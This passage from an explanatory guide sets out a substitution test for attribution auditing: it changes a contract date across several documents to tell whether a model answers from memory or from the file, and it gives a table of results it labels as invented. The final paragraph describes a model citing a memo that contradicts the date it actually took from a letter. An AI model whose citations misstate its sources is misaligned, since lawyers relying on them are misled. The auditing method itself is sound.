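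Like the memo in the contract case, the model's memory holds a second copy of the date, which makes the press release look unimportant. But an auditor can't delete the model's memory as they could the memo. Testing the press release alone doesn't help either, since the model gives the right date with no document at all. An auditor should therefore report the answer's probability without context beside every removal score. If that probability is high, the auditor can't tell from a low removal score which source the model used. Changing the date in the press release makes it conflict with the model's memory, so the auditor can see which one the model follows.

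### The substitution test on the contract case

For the lawyer's file, the test could work as follows:

1. **Ask without the file.** Measure the probability of "31 March 2025" when the model reads only the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) includes a check of this kind because a model may follow an altered text simply because it doesn't know the fact.
2. **Choose a plausible new date.** "31 May 2025" is close to the original and probably has the same number of tokens, which the auditor can check. The email's date, 30 June, would be a bad choice because the auditor couldn't tell which document the model had followed.
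3. **Replace every copy.** Besides the letter and the memo, the old date may appear in titles, file names, summaries or earlier messages, and in other forms such as "31/03/25" or "the end of March". If it appears in the question, the test can't separate memory from reading.
4. **Change nothing else.** *MemoReason* (2026) warns that rewriting a passage can alter its sentence structure and the position of the evidence. The prompt should also stay the same. As *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out, "based on this document" and "based on your own knowledge" call for different sources.
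5. **Run the model with the recorded selections, then rerun the selectors.** In both runs, the model has to recompute any cache entries that contain the new date.
6. **Change each document separately.** This shows which one the model follows when they disagree.
7. **Repeat with a second date**, such as 31 January 2025. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses pairs of documents that differ only in one invented value. If the answer follows both new dates, a lucky guess is very unlikely.

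The table gives invented results for the runs with recorded selections. The email still contains the wrong date, which accounts for most of the remaining probability.

| What the model reads | Probability of 31 March | Probability of 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Original file | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| New date in the letter and the memo | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| New date in the letter only | 0.24 | 0.66 |
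| New date in the memo only | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The model had not memorized the date, and its answer changes when both the letter and the memo change, so the date came from the file. When the two documents disagree, the letter affects the answer more, but the memo also has some effect. They agree in the original file, so these numbers don't measure how much each contributed to the original answer.

If the model still answers "31 March" after the auditor changes both documents, the auditor should first search the input for a copy that the edit missed. If there is none and the model also gives that date without the file, memory is the likely source. If the model gives both dates and questions the file's accuracy, it has read the new date. If it answers "30 June", it has switched to the email, and the auditor should try a more plausible replacement date before drawing conclusions about memory.

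The auditor should also compare the citations across these runs. Suppose the model answers with the letter's date in both runs where the documents disagree, but cites the memo each time. The cited memo contradicts the answer, and a lawyer who opened it would notice. In the original file, the same citation would look correct because both documents give 31 March.
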